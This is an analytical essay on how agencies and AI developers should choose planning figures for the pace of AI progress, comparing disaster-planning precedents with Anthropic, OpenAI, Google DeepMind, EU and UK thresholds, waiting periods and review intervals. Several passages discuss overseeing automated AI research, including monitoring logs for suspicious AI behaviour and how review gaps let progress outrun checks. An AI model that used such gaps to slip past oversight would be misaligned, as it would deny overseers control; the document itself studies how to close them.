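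This pessimistic scenario underestimated how fast the virus spread. SAGE assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, when one published estimate was 2.7 and another was between 4.7 and 6.6. It expected infections to double every four to six days. Later modelling suggests that total infections in England rose from between 20,000 and 28,000 on 2 March to about two million on 23 March, which implies that they doubled roughly every three and a quarter days.

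Birch doesn't think a more pessimistic scenario would have solved the problem, because a milder case may need a different strategy, not just less of the same one. If a vaccine was coming, suppressing the virus was much better than letting it spread slowly, even though suppression looked pointless in the worst case. Planning for AI could go wrong in the same way. An agency that assumes progress will be ten times faster than before might conclude that its tests will always be out of date and stop paying for them. It would badly regret that decision if progress were only twice as fast.

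Planners had reasons to concentrate on flu, the best-documented threat. UK government scientists counted four flu pandemics in a hundred years, the worst of which killed an estimated 200,000 people in England and Wales in 1918. But relying almost exclusively on a plan for flu was much less defensible. Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act in early 2020 because it was too focused on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

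The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended moving away from single worst cases and assessing a wider range of scenarios. The government has followed this advice only in part. The 2026 guide bases its pandemic planning on an unknown disease instead of flu and puts the likelihood of such a pandemic at 5% to 25% over five years. It still assumes that half the population falls ill, but warns that the true share could be higher or lower. The register still uses one reasonable worst case for most risks.

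### When people mistake a high figure for a forecast

Climate researchers have argued for longer about a high figure. RCP8.5 is a greenhouse gas emissions scenario named for the extra heating it would cause by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its developers intended it as a high case, near the top of the range of scenarios without climate policy. But many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it showed what would happen unless governments did more.

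The climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that RCP8.5 requires about five times as much coal use by the end of the century, which looked less and less plausible as clean energy became cheaper. They expected existing policies to lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) that total emissions since 2005 had matched the scenario to within 1%, and that it would remain the best match until the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended heavily on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were likely to fall well below the scenario.

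A scenario can match fifteen years of emissions and still be a poor guide to 2100, so both sides may have been right about different periods. RCP8.5 is useful for testing how flood defences would cope with extreme warming, but it is misleading as the baseline for judging a policy. A policy that limits warming to 2.5°C appears to prevent 2.5°C of warming if the alternative is the 5°C of RCP8.5, but only 0.5°C if the alternative is 3°C. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it credited its safety programme with preventing all the damage from a tenfold pace that would probably never have happened.

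RCP8.5 and the figure of 65,000 deaths both misled people who didn't know what they were for. Hine suggested publishing scientists' forecasts regularly, so that no single number would attract so much attention. An agency could also publish its planning figure beside the most likely value, with a probability for each. It might announce that it expects the pace to double but is building tests for a tenfold pace, which it considers about 14% likely. Some newspapers would still print only the larger number, but readers could easily find the other one.

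### How high is credible?

Anyone preparing for the highest credible value has to decide which values are too high to be credible. If 10x is credible, somebody will argue that 11x is too, and the same argument applies to each higher value. Planners have tried several ways to set a limit.

One test of whether a high estimate is credible is whether a known mechanism could produce it. A pace of 10x passes this test because AI that does its own research could produce it in Davidson and Houlden's model. But a mechanism sets an upper limit only if something eventually stops it. In their model, progress stops when software reaches the physical limit on its efficiency, which could be too far away to help a planner. Similarly, scientists in 2009 knew that the flu virus could mutate, become resistant to drugs or return in a deadlier second wave, but they couldn't work out from this how many people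 would die.

Planners can take a figure from historical precedent, as British flu planners did, but that excludes anything new. The large jumps that AI Impacts verified are precedents for a sudden step, but there is no precedent for a technology taking over its own development. Precedent therefore works better as a lower limit on the highest credible pace, which can't reasonably be below the twofold pace that METR has already measured at Anthropic.

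A probability floor is less objective than it sounds, because someone still has to estimate the probability. Bradley and Roussos, in *Following the Science*, quote a floor of 1 in 20,000 from an earlier British register. If that covered five years, it was the same as 1 in 100,000 a year. For an event with no track record, nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from a chance of 1 in a million. The older internal guidance misprints the floor as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million.

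Low probability floors also allow absurd values when the distribution has a fat tail. If the chance of exceeding a multiple m is again 1/(1 + m), a floor of 1% allows values up to 99x, and a floor of 0.001% allows values up to 99,999x. For AI, a floor is useful only if it is high enough for forecasters to have some basis for their estimates. A floor of 1% might work for the agency. All three groups give 10x at least a 1% chance, so 10x would count as credible whichever group the agency trusted.

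The test that British officials rely on most is whether a planning figure can be defended when experts challenge it, and the quality of that test depends on who challenges the figure. In 2009 people had doubts but offered no alternative. In 2020 SAGE planned with a rate of spread well below some published estimates, and the inquiry later found that "groupthink" had often undermined advisory groups. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, a review of the British method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty. Scenarios give experts more to challenge than a single number does. An agency could go further by appointing one person to argue for a higher figure and another for a lower one.

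The tests work best together. The agency could ask for a mechanism with an estimate for each step, then have outside experts challenge the estimates. It could discard the result if every group gives it less than a 1% chance. The agency will still have to make a judgement, but a rough one is often enough. As in Nordhaus's example of the building code, it can stop considering higher values once they would no longer change the plan. For example, it doesn't need to decide whether 20x is credible if automated tests designed for 10x would work equally well at 20x.

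### Matching the value to the decision

Bradley and Roussos separate decisions about capacity from decisions about policy. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to free can sensibly use a worst case, because running out may be bad enough to justify freeing beds that go unused. A government deciding whether to impose a lockdown can't use a worst case in the same way, because the number of cases depends on its decision. For AI, an agency can use a tenfold pace to decide how large its testing system should be. A government considering whether to slow AI research should compare the results of each policy across the whole range of possible paces.

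Different organisations may also need different figures for the same emergency. British flu guidance, in a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), told local planners to aim to cope with between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths nationally. For a death toll as high as 750,000, they would need help from central government. Hine pointed out that ministers still had to decide whether to pay for that help in advance. An AI testing agency could divide the work similarly, covering a threefold pace with its own staff and arranging to borrow staff from other agencies for anything faster.

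| Decision | Value to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Annual running costs | Most likely value, plus a reserve | The agency can adjust the budget within months |
| Contract staff available within weeks | Most likely value | A shortage doesn't last long |
| Emergency contracts and legal powers | Highest credible value | They take too long to arrange once a jump has begun |
| Protection against theft of a dangerous model | Highest credible value, if the protection would work at that level | Nobody can recover a stolen model |
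| Slowing AI research | The whole range | The decision changes the pace |
| Public statements | Both values, with probabilities | People may mistake a single figure for a forecast |

The hardest decisions concern expensive projects that take years and would be useful only at the highest credible pace. An agency may be unable to justify building a second secure laboratory for a jump that probably won't come. But it can still choose a site, finish the designs and obtain the permits, which cost much less than the building. If this preparation cuts construction time from eighteen months to six, the agency would fall four years behind instead of twelve at a tenfold pace.

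## What figures do AI developers and governments plan around?

Few organisations publish a planning figure for the pace of AI progress. Anthropic comes closest, because its safety policy uses a doubling of that pace as a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently, and governments have mostly avoided giving a number.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which the company calls "dramatic acceleration", is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress in AI's overall capabilities at double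 the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

In Anthropic's example, effective computing power grows ninefold in a baseline year, because the company uses three times as much hardware and its algorithms become three times as efficient. A year at double the baseline rate would multiply computing power by 81 (9²). A year at 1.9 times the baseline rate would multiply it by about 65, and a year at 2.8 times by about 470.

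To meet the policy's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Older versions of the policy used the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. In its notes on the policy's revisions, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress. So the twelvefold productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported don't count towards the threshold.

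### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the company below the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the company's successive statements, quotes the public version as describing an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a multiplier of 1.97x from figures in the private version. At that rate, one year produces as much progress as 23.6 months at the earlier pace, about eleven days short of the threshold.

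METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then. METR's wider study, published in November, put the multiplier at 1.9x. thezvi quotes METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared the study with the policy and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

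Anthropic changed its position in the filings for its initial public offering. On 2 November it warned investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. But in the technical documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation covers one model, while the filing is based partly on a forecast of the company's progress.

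Whether Anthropic has crossed the 2x threshold depends on which number it uses. METR's central estimate is slightly below 2x, but its 95% interval runs from 1.5x to 2.8x. Taking 1.9x as the median and fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to the upper half of that interval gives about a 40% chance that the true multiplier is above 2x. By the reasoning used to choose planning figures, Anthropic should then act as if it had crossed the threshold whenever failing to act would be more than 1.5 times as bad as acting needlessly. That seems likely for most of the security and monitoring work that the policy requires.

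Counting only AI's contribution gives a lower figure of about 1.7x, because METR attributes about 80% of the extra 0.9x to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). But Anthropic's wording requires only that total progress double and that AI be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. An 80% share easily meets the second condition. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes a podcast on AI risk, cites Anthropic's data as a further sign of AI's role. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

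The threshold is harder to cross when progress is compared with the pace without AI. On METR's figures, that pace would be about 1.2x, and the measured 1.9x is only about 1.6 times as fast. If "the rate we'd expect" without AI means today's 1.2x, Anthropic would need a total pace of about 2.4x to cross the threshold.

According to 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord reads the index scores as showing an even smaller speed-up, with progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and Ord allows for the one-off jump in ability that such runs usually bring. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. That is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence is enough to meet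 Ord's objection.

In November, Anthropic avoided most of this argument by relying on the word "expect". Allowing expectations makes sense because by the time benchmark scores reveal a faster trend, the company has already done the research behind it. METR published its study about thirteen months after the acceleration began. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, that is as much progress as about two years would have brought before. Anthropic told investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

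Nobody outside Anthropic can test this expectation, because the company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic compared the threshold with a value supported by evidence in August, but with an unpublished forecast in November. An outside agency that adopted the same trigger would have to make its own forecast or trust Anthropic's.

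### What happens after the threshold

Reaching the threshold obliges Anthropic to prepare more than to slow down. It plans to log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to check Claude's behaviour systematically and to test its own safeguards well enough to find more weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. If a risk report covers models past the threshold and its redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version.

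Anthropic has promised to delay development only if it has such a model, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. Since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, these conditions may seldom be met. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but declines to promise that it will follow them alone.

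For security, Anthropic plans around a figure much closer to the highest credible value. Through its research projects, it aims for unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it bases its recommendations for the industry on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Such protection takes a long time to develop, so a company that waited for a measured doubling before starting would probably finish too late. Anthropic had launched these projects by April 2026, seven months before it declared the threshold met.

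### Waiting periods

Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a news article. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The rule would apply to models that developers use only internally, as it must to be effective, because an unreleased model can still help to build the next one. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release a model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos.

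Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the feedback loop under control and give people time to study a new model before it helped to build its successor. This is a reason to wait, but it doesn't explain why 60 days would be better than 30 or 180.

A rough calculation shows what pace each length of wait suits. If every generation of models has to wait W days before working on the next, the loop can turn at most 365/W times a year, which is 26 times with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. If each generation adds as much capability as six months of research did at the earlier pace, the loop could run at up to 13x with a 14-day wait, 3x with a 60-day wait and 2x with a 90-day wait. Training time would lower these limits, while work by older models during the wait would raise them. Amodei's proposal therefore fits a pace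 between METR's central estimate and 3x, the highest pace that METR said wouldn't surprise it. The 14-day rule would barely slow even a tenfold pace.

Anthropic's recent schedule suggests that the longer wait would matter in practice. According to The Indian Express, the company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. If Anthropic had waited 60 to 90 days before using Model 2 to work on its successors, that work couldn't have started until about September or October, when Model 3 was finished or nearly finished. A 14-day wait would have let it start by mid-August at the latest.

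A wait is also much less useful if it ends before the people studying the model have reached a conclusion. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a risk report. A 60-day wait would allow for a review of that length and leave the company a month to respond, but a 14-day wait would be too short.

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would set companies back less than a complete halt of the same length, since people and older models could continue the research. But if it slowed American companies by its full length even once, it would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead.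 Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is more worried about who would enforce the rules, and argues that Amodei has planned carefully for controlling AI but not for controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also argues that if only companies with large legal teams can cope with the rules, those companies will write them and shut out competitors. That objection applies to a wait of any length, but the power to extend the wait strengthens it.

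Others think Anthropic's plans don't go far enough. thezvi calls the standards it is setting woefully inadequate and suspects companies could easily satisfy auditors with empty reports. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks this objection is weaker than Amodei supposes because the American lead is large. A critic who thinks people can't yet make such models safe wouldn't accept 90 days either, because the time needed would depend on solving the safety problem.

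### How often should someone check?

A regulator or company that reviews AI models at fixed intervals allows a certain amount of progress between one review and the next. Measured in months of earlier progress, it is

progress between reviews = speed-up multiplier × interval

To let through no more than six months of earlier progress, a reviewer has to divide six months by the multiplier.

| Pace | Longest interval that lets through six months of earlier progress | Earlier progress between three-monthly reviews | Earlier progress between six-monthly reviews |
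|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1.9x | 3.2 months | 5.7 months | 11.4 months |
| 3x | 2 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 10x | 18 days | 2.5 years | 5 years |

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At its measured pace of 1.9x, AI would advance in three months by about 5.7 months of progress at the earlier pace, just within the six-month limit, and in six months by about 11.4. The reports can also be up to 30 days out of date when they appear, so a model that arrives just after the cut-off for one report might wait seven months for the next. In that time, AI would advance by more than 13 months of progress at the earlier pace. To reduce this gap, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. At 10x, AI would advance by about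 ten months of progress at the earlier pace in those 30 days.

The review takes time as well. If it lasts r months and the models continue to improve meanwhile, the longest interval falls to

interval = (allowed progress ÷ multiplier) − r

With a one-month review and an allowance of six months of progress, the interval is 2.2 months at 1.9x and one month at 3x. At 10x no interval is short enough, because ten months of progress would happen during the review alone. The reviewers would have to finish in less than 18 days, or the developer would have to stop using the new model for research until they finished. A waiting period imposes that pause, though older models could still contribute to progress.

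Choosing how often to review models also means choosing a planning figure. The agency that tests for dangerous abilities might review models every 3.2 months because it expects progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace. If progress then speeds up to 3 times that pace, models will advance between reviews by as much as they used to in about nine and a half months. At 10 times, they will advance by more than two and a half years' worth. The agency could review every 18 days from the start, but its staff would spend most of their time on models that had barely changed.

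Frequent reviews can also be less thorough. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months, and the company once finished three days late because its staff wanted to test more thoroughly. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That was a reasonable tradeoff at the earlier pace of progress, but if progress is 1.9 times as fast, almost a year's worth now happens between reviews. Anthropic's current policy requires reports at fixed intervals and extra analyses when a model is significantly more dangerous, which partly avoids this problem if the company recognises such models in time.

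### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set its most serious threshold for AI self-improvement much higher than Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, one sign of the "critical" level is a generation's worth of improvement five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. The other is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. At this level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A lower level, "high", applies when a model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

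A company at 1.9x would be just under Anthropic's 2x threshold and far below OpenAI's critical threshold of 5x. The difference makes some sense, because Anthropic mainly promises more preparation, while OpenAI promises to stop, which is much more drastic and calls for a higher trigger. But OpenAI didn't derive the factor of five from a forecast or by weighing the consequences. It is also unclear how OpenAI's recent record counts. Its log-perplexity has been falling about seven times as fast as before, which is more than a factor of five, but a fall in pretraining loss isn't the same as a new generation of finished models.

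According to The Indian Express, OpenAI plans its own research around the goal of having an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and claims strong progress towards it. Because the date is a goal, it isn't necessarily the most likely date or the earliest credible one.

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a serious acceleration. If algorithms provide half of all progress, tripling their pace doubles the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2), so this was close to Anthropic's threshold. The September 2025 version drops the number and refers only to progress that accelerates substantially from historical rates. That wording lets the company consider evidence that a single multiplier would miss, but it also lets the company argue that 1.9x,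 or even 3x, isn't substantial. The threshold for full automation is more definite and applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

OpenAI has also proposed limits based on log-perplexity. With these, a regulator could require a review whenever log-perplexity falls by a set amount, so it wouldn't have to predict the pace of progress as it would with fixed review dates. If that amount were 0.02, for example, reviews would have come about eleven months apart at OpenAI's rate before February 2026 and about 47 days apart afterwards. This method would still miss improvements from reinforcement learning.

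A limit at a particular score needs more justification. OpenAI thinks further transformative abilities are most likely to appear at 0.68 to 0.70, which makes that range the natural place for a limit. This estimate is based mainly on one company's experience that groundbreaking mathematics appeared at 0.76. A regulator planning for the highest credible danger would set the limit above 0.70, because the abilities might appear before the score falls to that level.

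### European and British plans

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI law. Companies that sign it decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and they must keep a safety margin below that level. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, but requires it to allow for tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities, safeguards that people get around, and improvements made after the assessment.

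A company can estimate part of the margin from the interval between reviews. Signatories generally have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. To allow for the improvement that could occur in that time, the margin should cover 11.4 months of progress at the earlier pace if the pace rises 1.9x, and five years if it rises 10x. In practice, each company chooses its own planning figure, so two companies could follow the code with very different margins. The European Commission could reduce this difference by asking each company to state the pace it assumed.

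Such a margin is also hard to measure. Anthropic's first policy required tests with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, so that a model that passed would remain safe for some time. The company later admitted that it couldn't confidently predict what a model would be able to do after such an increase, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. A numerical margin therefore protects less than it appears to if nobody can tell how quickly abilities will grow within it.

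Britain has used scenarios instead. In 2023, the Government Office for Science published five possible futures for AI in 2030, which differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it and how safe it is. In one, AI falls short of expectations. The scenarios have no probabilities, and none serves as the expected outcome or the reasonable worst case. Officials can use them to find policies that would fail in at least one of the futures, which is what the Covid-19 inquiry wanted from emergency planners. But an agency can't use them to work out how many testers to hire, because they don't specify how fast AI advances each year.

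| Organisation and plan | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threshold for automated research | 2x overall progress | An evidenced or expected pace, with no calculation behind the factor of 2 |
| Anthropic, security research | The world's best-resourced attackers | Highest credible value |
| Amodei, proposed waiting period | 60 to 90 days | Time to study models and control the feedback loop; roughly suits an evidenced pace of 2x to 3x |
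| OpenAI, critical level (2025) | 5x, sustained for several months | No reason given for the factor |
| OpenAI, log-perplexity | Further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 | Most likely value, projected from its own record |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025) | "Substantial", without a number | No reason given for leaving the size open |
| European Union, code of practice | A safety margin of unstated size | Each company chooses |
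| UK, scenarios for 2030 | Five futures, without probabilities | A range of plausible outcomes |

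## What is wrong with planning on a figure below the evidence?

An agency that still plans for AI to progress at its 2024 pace is preparing for slower progress than METR has already measured at Anthropic. Critics of such plans object that the planners use a figure lower than existing measurements support and don't say why. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, an agency that staffed itself for two years of progress would face 3.8 years' worth in that time.

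Refusing to prepare for 10x is easier to justify than refusing to prepare for 1.9x, because nobody has measured a tenfold pace. The 10x figure comes from models of what might happen once AI takes over research, and a planner can reject those models. To reject 1.9x, a planner has to find a fault in the measurement or show that it doesn't apply, perhaps because the agency tests only AI systems from companies that haven't sped up.

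A low figure can also be reasonable if preparing too much is unusually expensive. If one unit too much costs four times as much as one unit too little, the newsvendor rule gives the 20% quantile. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the lower half of METR's interval, puts that quantile at about 1.7x. If METR's looser low value of 1.3x is the 10% quantile, the 20% quantile is about 1.5x. The agency would have to show that its costs were far more lopsided than this to justify planning for 1x.

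### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached at a nearby port. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure to 5.7 metres and, in 2009, to 6.1 metres. But in 2002 a government panel had warned that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including the stretch opposite the plant, where none had been recorded. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake there and found that the water would reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

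On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded that ground to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO had regarded the 15.7-metre figure as a trial calculation about a hypothetical earthquake. In July 2008 its managers heard that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method had produced the lower figures, to study the matter further. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

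So TEPCO had a reason to doubt 15.7 metres, but a much weaker one to stay at 6.1. In 2008 it had also modelled an earthquake of the year 869, whose tsunami had left sand far inland, and got waves of about 9 metres. Those wouldn't have reached the reactor buildings, but they would have swamped the seawater pumps, which stood at 4 metres. One could call 15.7 metres the highest credible value and 9 metres close to the evidenced value, and TEPCO had protected the plant against less than either.

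In its 2015 report on the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised TEPCO for taking no interim measures while the study continued, and the regulator for not demanding any. Measures cheaper than a seawall were available. Farther south, the operator of the Tokai Daini plant had begun raising the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was not quite complete in March 2011, and one of the three pumps for the emergency generators flooded, but the other two kept working.

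Japanese judges have disagreed about how seriously TEPCO should have taken the 2008 calculation. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen for failing to act on it, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that order in 2025. In a separate case in 2022, Japan's Supreme Court found that a seawall designed for the calculated tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which came from a much larger earthquake and a different direction. That finding is a good argument against relying on a seawall alone, but a weaker excuse for planning on 6.1 metres, because watertight rooms for generators and batteries would have helped whatever direction the water came from.

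### Sea level in 2007

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, projected in 2007 that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The IPCC noted beside the range that it excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. The projections kept that flow at the rate observed between 1993 and 2003, because scientists couldn't yet model how it would change. The IPCC added that if the flow grew in proportion to the rise in temperature, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher, and that larger increases were possible.

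The IPCC gave its reason openly, but anyone who copied the range without the note was planning for no acceleration in the ice. The earlier assessment, from 2001, had given 9 to 88 centimetres. The two ranges didn't cover the same uncertainties, but readers could easily take the drop in the upper end as good news. Yet measurements showed that the sea had been rising near the top of the earlier projections since 1990, as Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2007.

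Some planners added back what the IPCC had left out. In 2009 the Australian state of New South Wales started from 59 centimetres, added 20 for faster ice flow and 14 for regional differences, and rounded the total down to 90. A Dutch government commission chose a range of 65 to 130 centimetres in 2008. British scientists gave planners a separate extreme scenario of up to 190 centimetres. These additions were imprecise, but the evidence supported each of them better than adding nothing.

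In 2010 North Carolina's science panel recommended planning for a sea-level rise of one metre by 2100. A group representing coastal counties and developers objected, and in 2012 the legislature barred state agencies from adopting any rate of sea-level rise for regulation until 2016. An early draft of the law would have let officials extrapolate only from historical records, without any acceleration. Planners who extend an old AI trend because it has the longest record also assume that there will be no acceleration.

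The IPCC's later ranges for sea level rise included rapid ice flow. For high emissions, its 2013 report projected a rise of 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100, and its 2021 report projected 63 to 101 centimetres, counting from a slightly different starting date. The 2021 report also said that a rise approaching two metres couldn't be ruled out.

### AI forecasts that proved too low

AI forecasters have often had to revise their forecasts toward faster progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for the following summer. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and it solved about 50%. On a broad set of exam questions they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Models' resistance to doctored images was slightly worse than they expected. Grey and Segerie's *The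 AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still described capabilities as often arriving faster than experts expect. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

Some people who follow AI closely made low forecasts for 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. METR's interval for Anthropic starts higher, at 1.5x. Over a two-year budget, Greenblatt's range would mean 2.3 to 2.6 years of progress at the earlier pace.

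In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years, provided the results were easy to check. But he doubted that such abilities had yet made whole companies much more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a suggestion that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. Taken literally, this means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely. METR's result doesn't refute him on this point, because a company can double its pace of progress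 without its staff becoming four times as productive.

When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group studied. METR suggests they were thinking of earlier findings that people overrate the help they get from AI.

The best known of those findings came from METR's own 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

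That result was good reason to distrust self-reports, but by early 2026 the same kind of trial had become biased towards low results. METR (2026) found that more programmers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour, so the trial was losing those who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who remained said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A planner who still applied the 2025 discount would have been correcting for an error that had partly reversed.

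### Does a large update reveal an earlier mistake?

After METR published its study of Anthropic, several prominent forecasters changed their minds. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that could do all parts of AI research better than people from 2030 to 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the same group, had given the acceleration about a 4% chance. Zvi approves of such changes but argues that anyone who needed a large one had made a mistake earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

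A single large change is weak evidence of a mistake. Someone who starts at 15% and handles new evidence perfectly has up to a 50% chance of reaching 30% at some point. If the chance were higher, the average later probability would exceed 15%, and the forecaster should have started higher. Greenblatt's change is therefore consistent with good forecasting, as is the occurrence of an event that was given a 4% chance.

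Repeated revisions in the same direction are much harder to excuse. Good forecasters can't predict which way they will next revise a forecast, because if they could, they would already have revised it. In forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, each month that passes without reaching it should also push the predicted date slightly later. A forecaster who still keeps moving the date earlier has probably been giving too little weight to the possibility of fast progress.

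Zvi's criticism also applies where the evidence was already public. About six weeks before he wrote, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Kwa's disputed estimate of more than 2x per researcher had been public since July. People could reasonably doubt the 1.5x figure, because it was Anthropic's own estimate and the company was preparing to sell shares. But anyone whose plan still assumed 1.3x in October was using a lower figure than Anthropic had published, and needed to explain why they didn't believe Anthropic's.

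### Seven months or four?

METR originally estimated, based on models from 2019 onwards, that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. Newer data suggested about four months for recent models. METR measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success, and projections from that point at the two rates soon diverge.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 167 hours (one working month) |
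|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 16 hours | 11x | 52 hours | 36 months |
| 4 months | 8x | 39 hours | 64x | 308 hours | 20 months |

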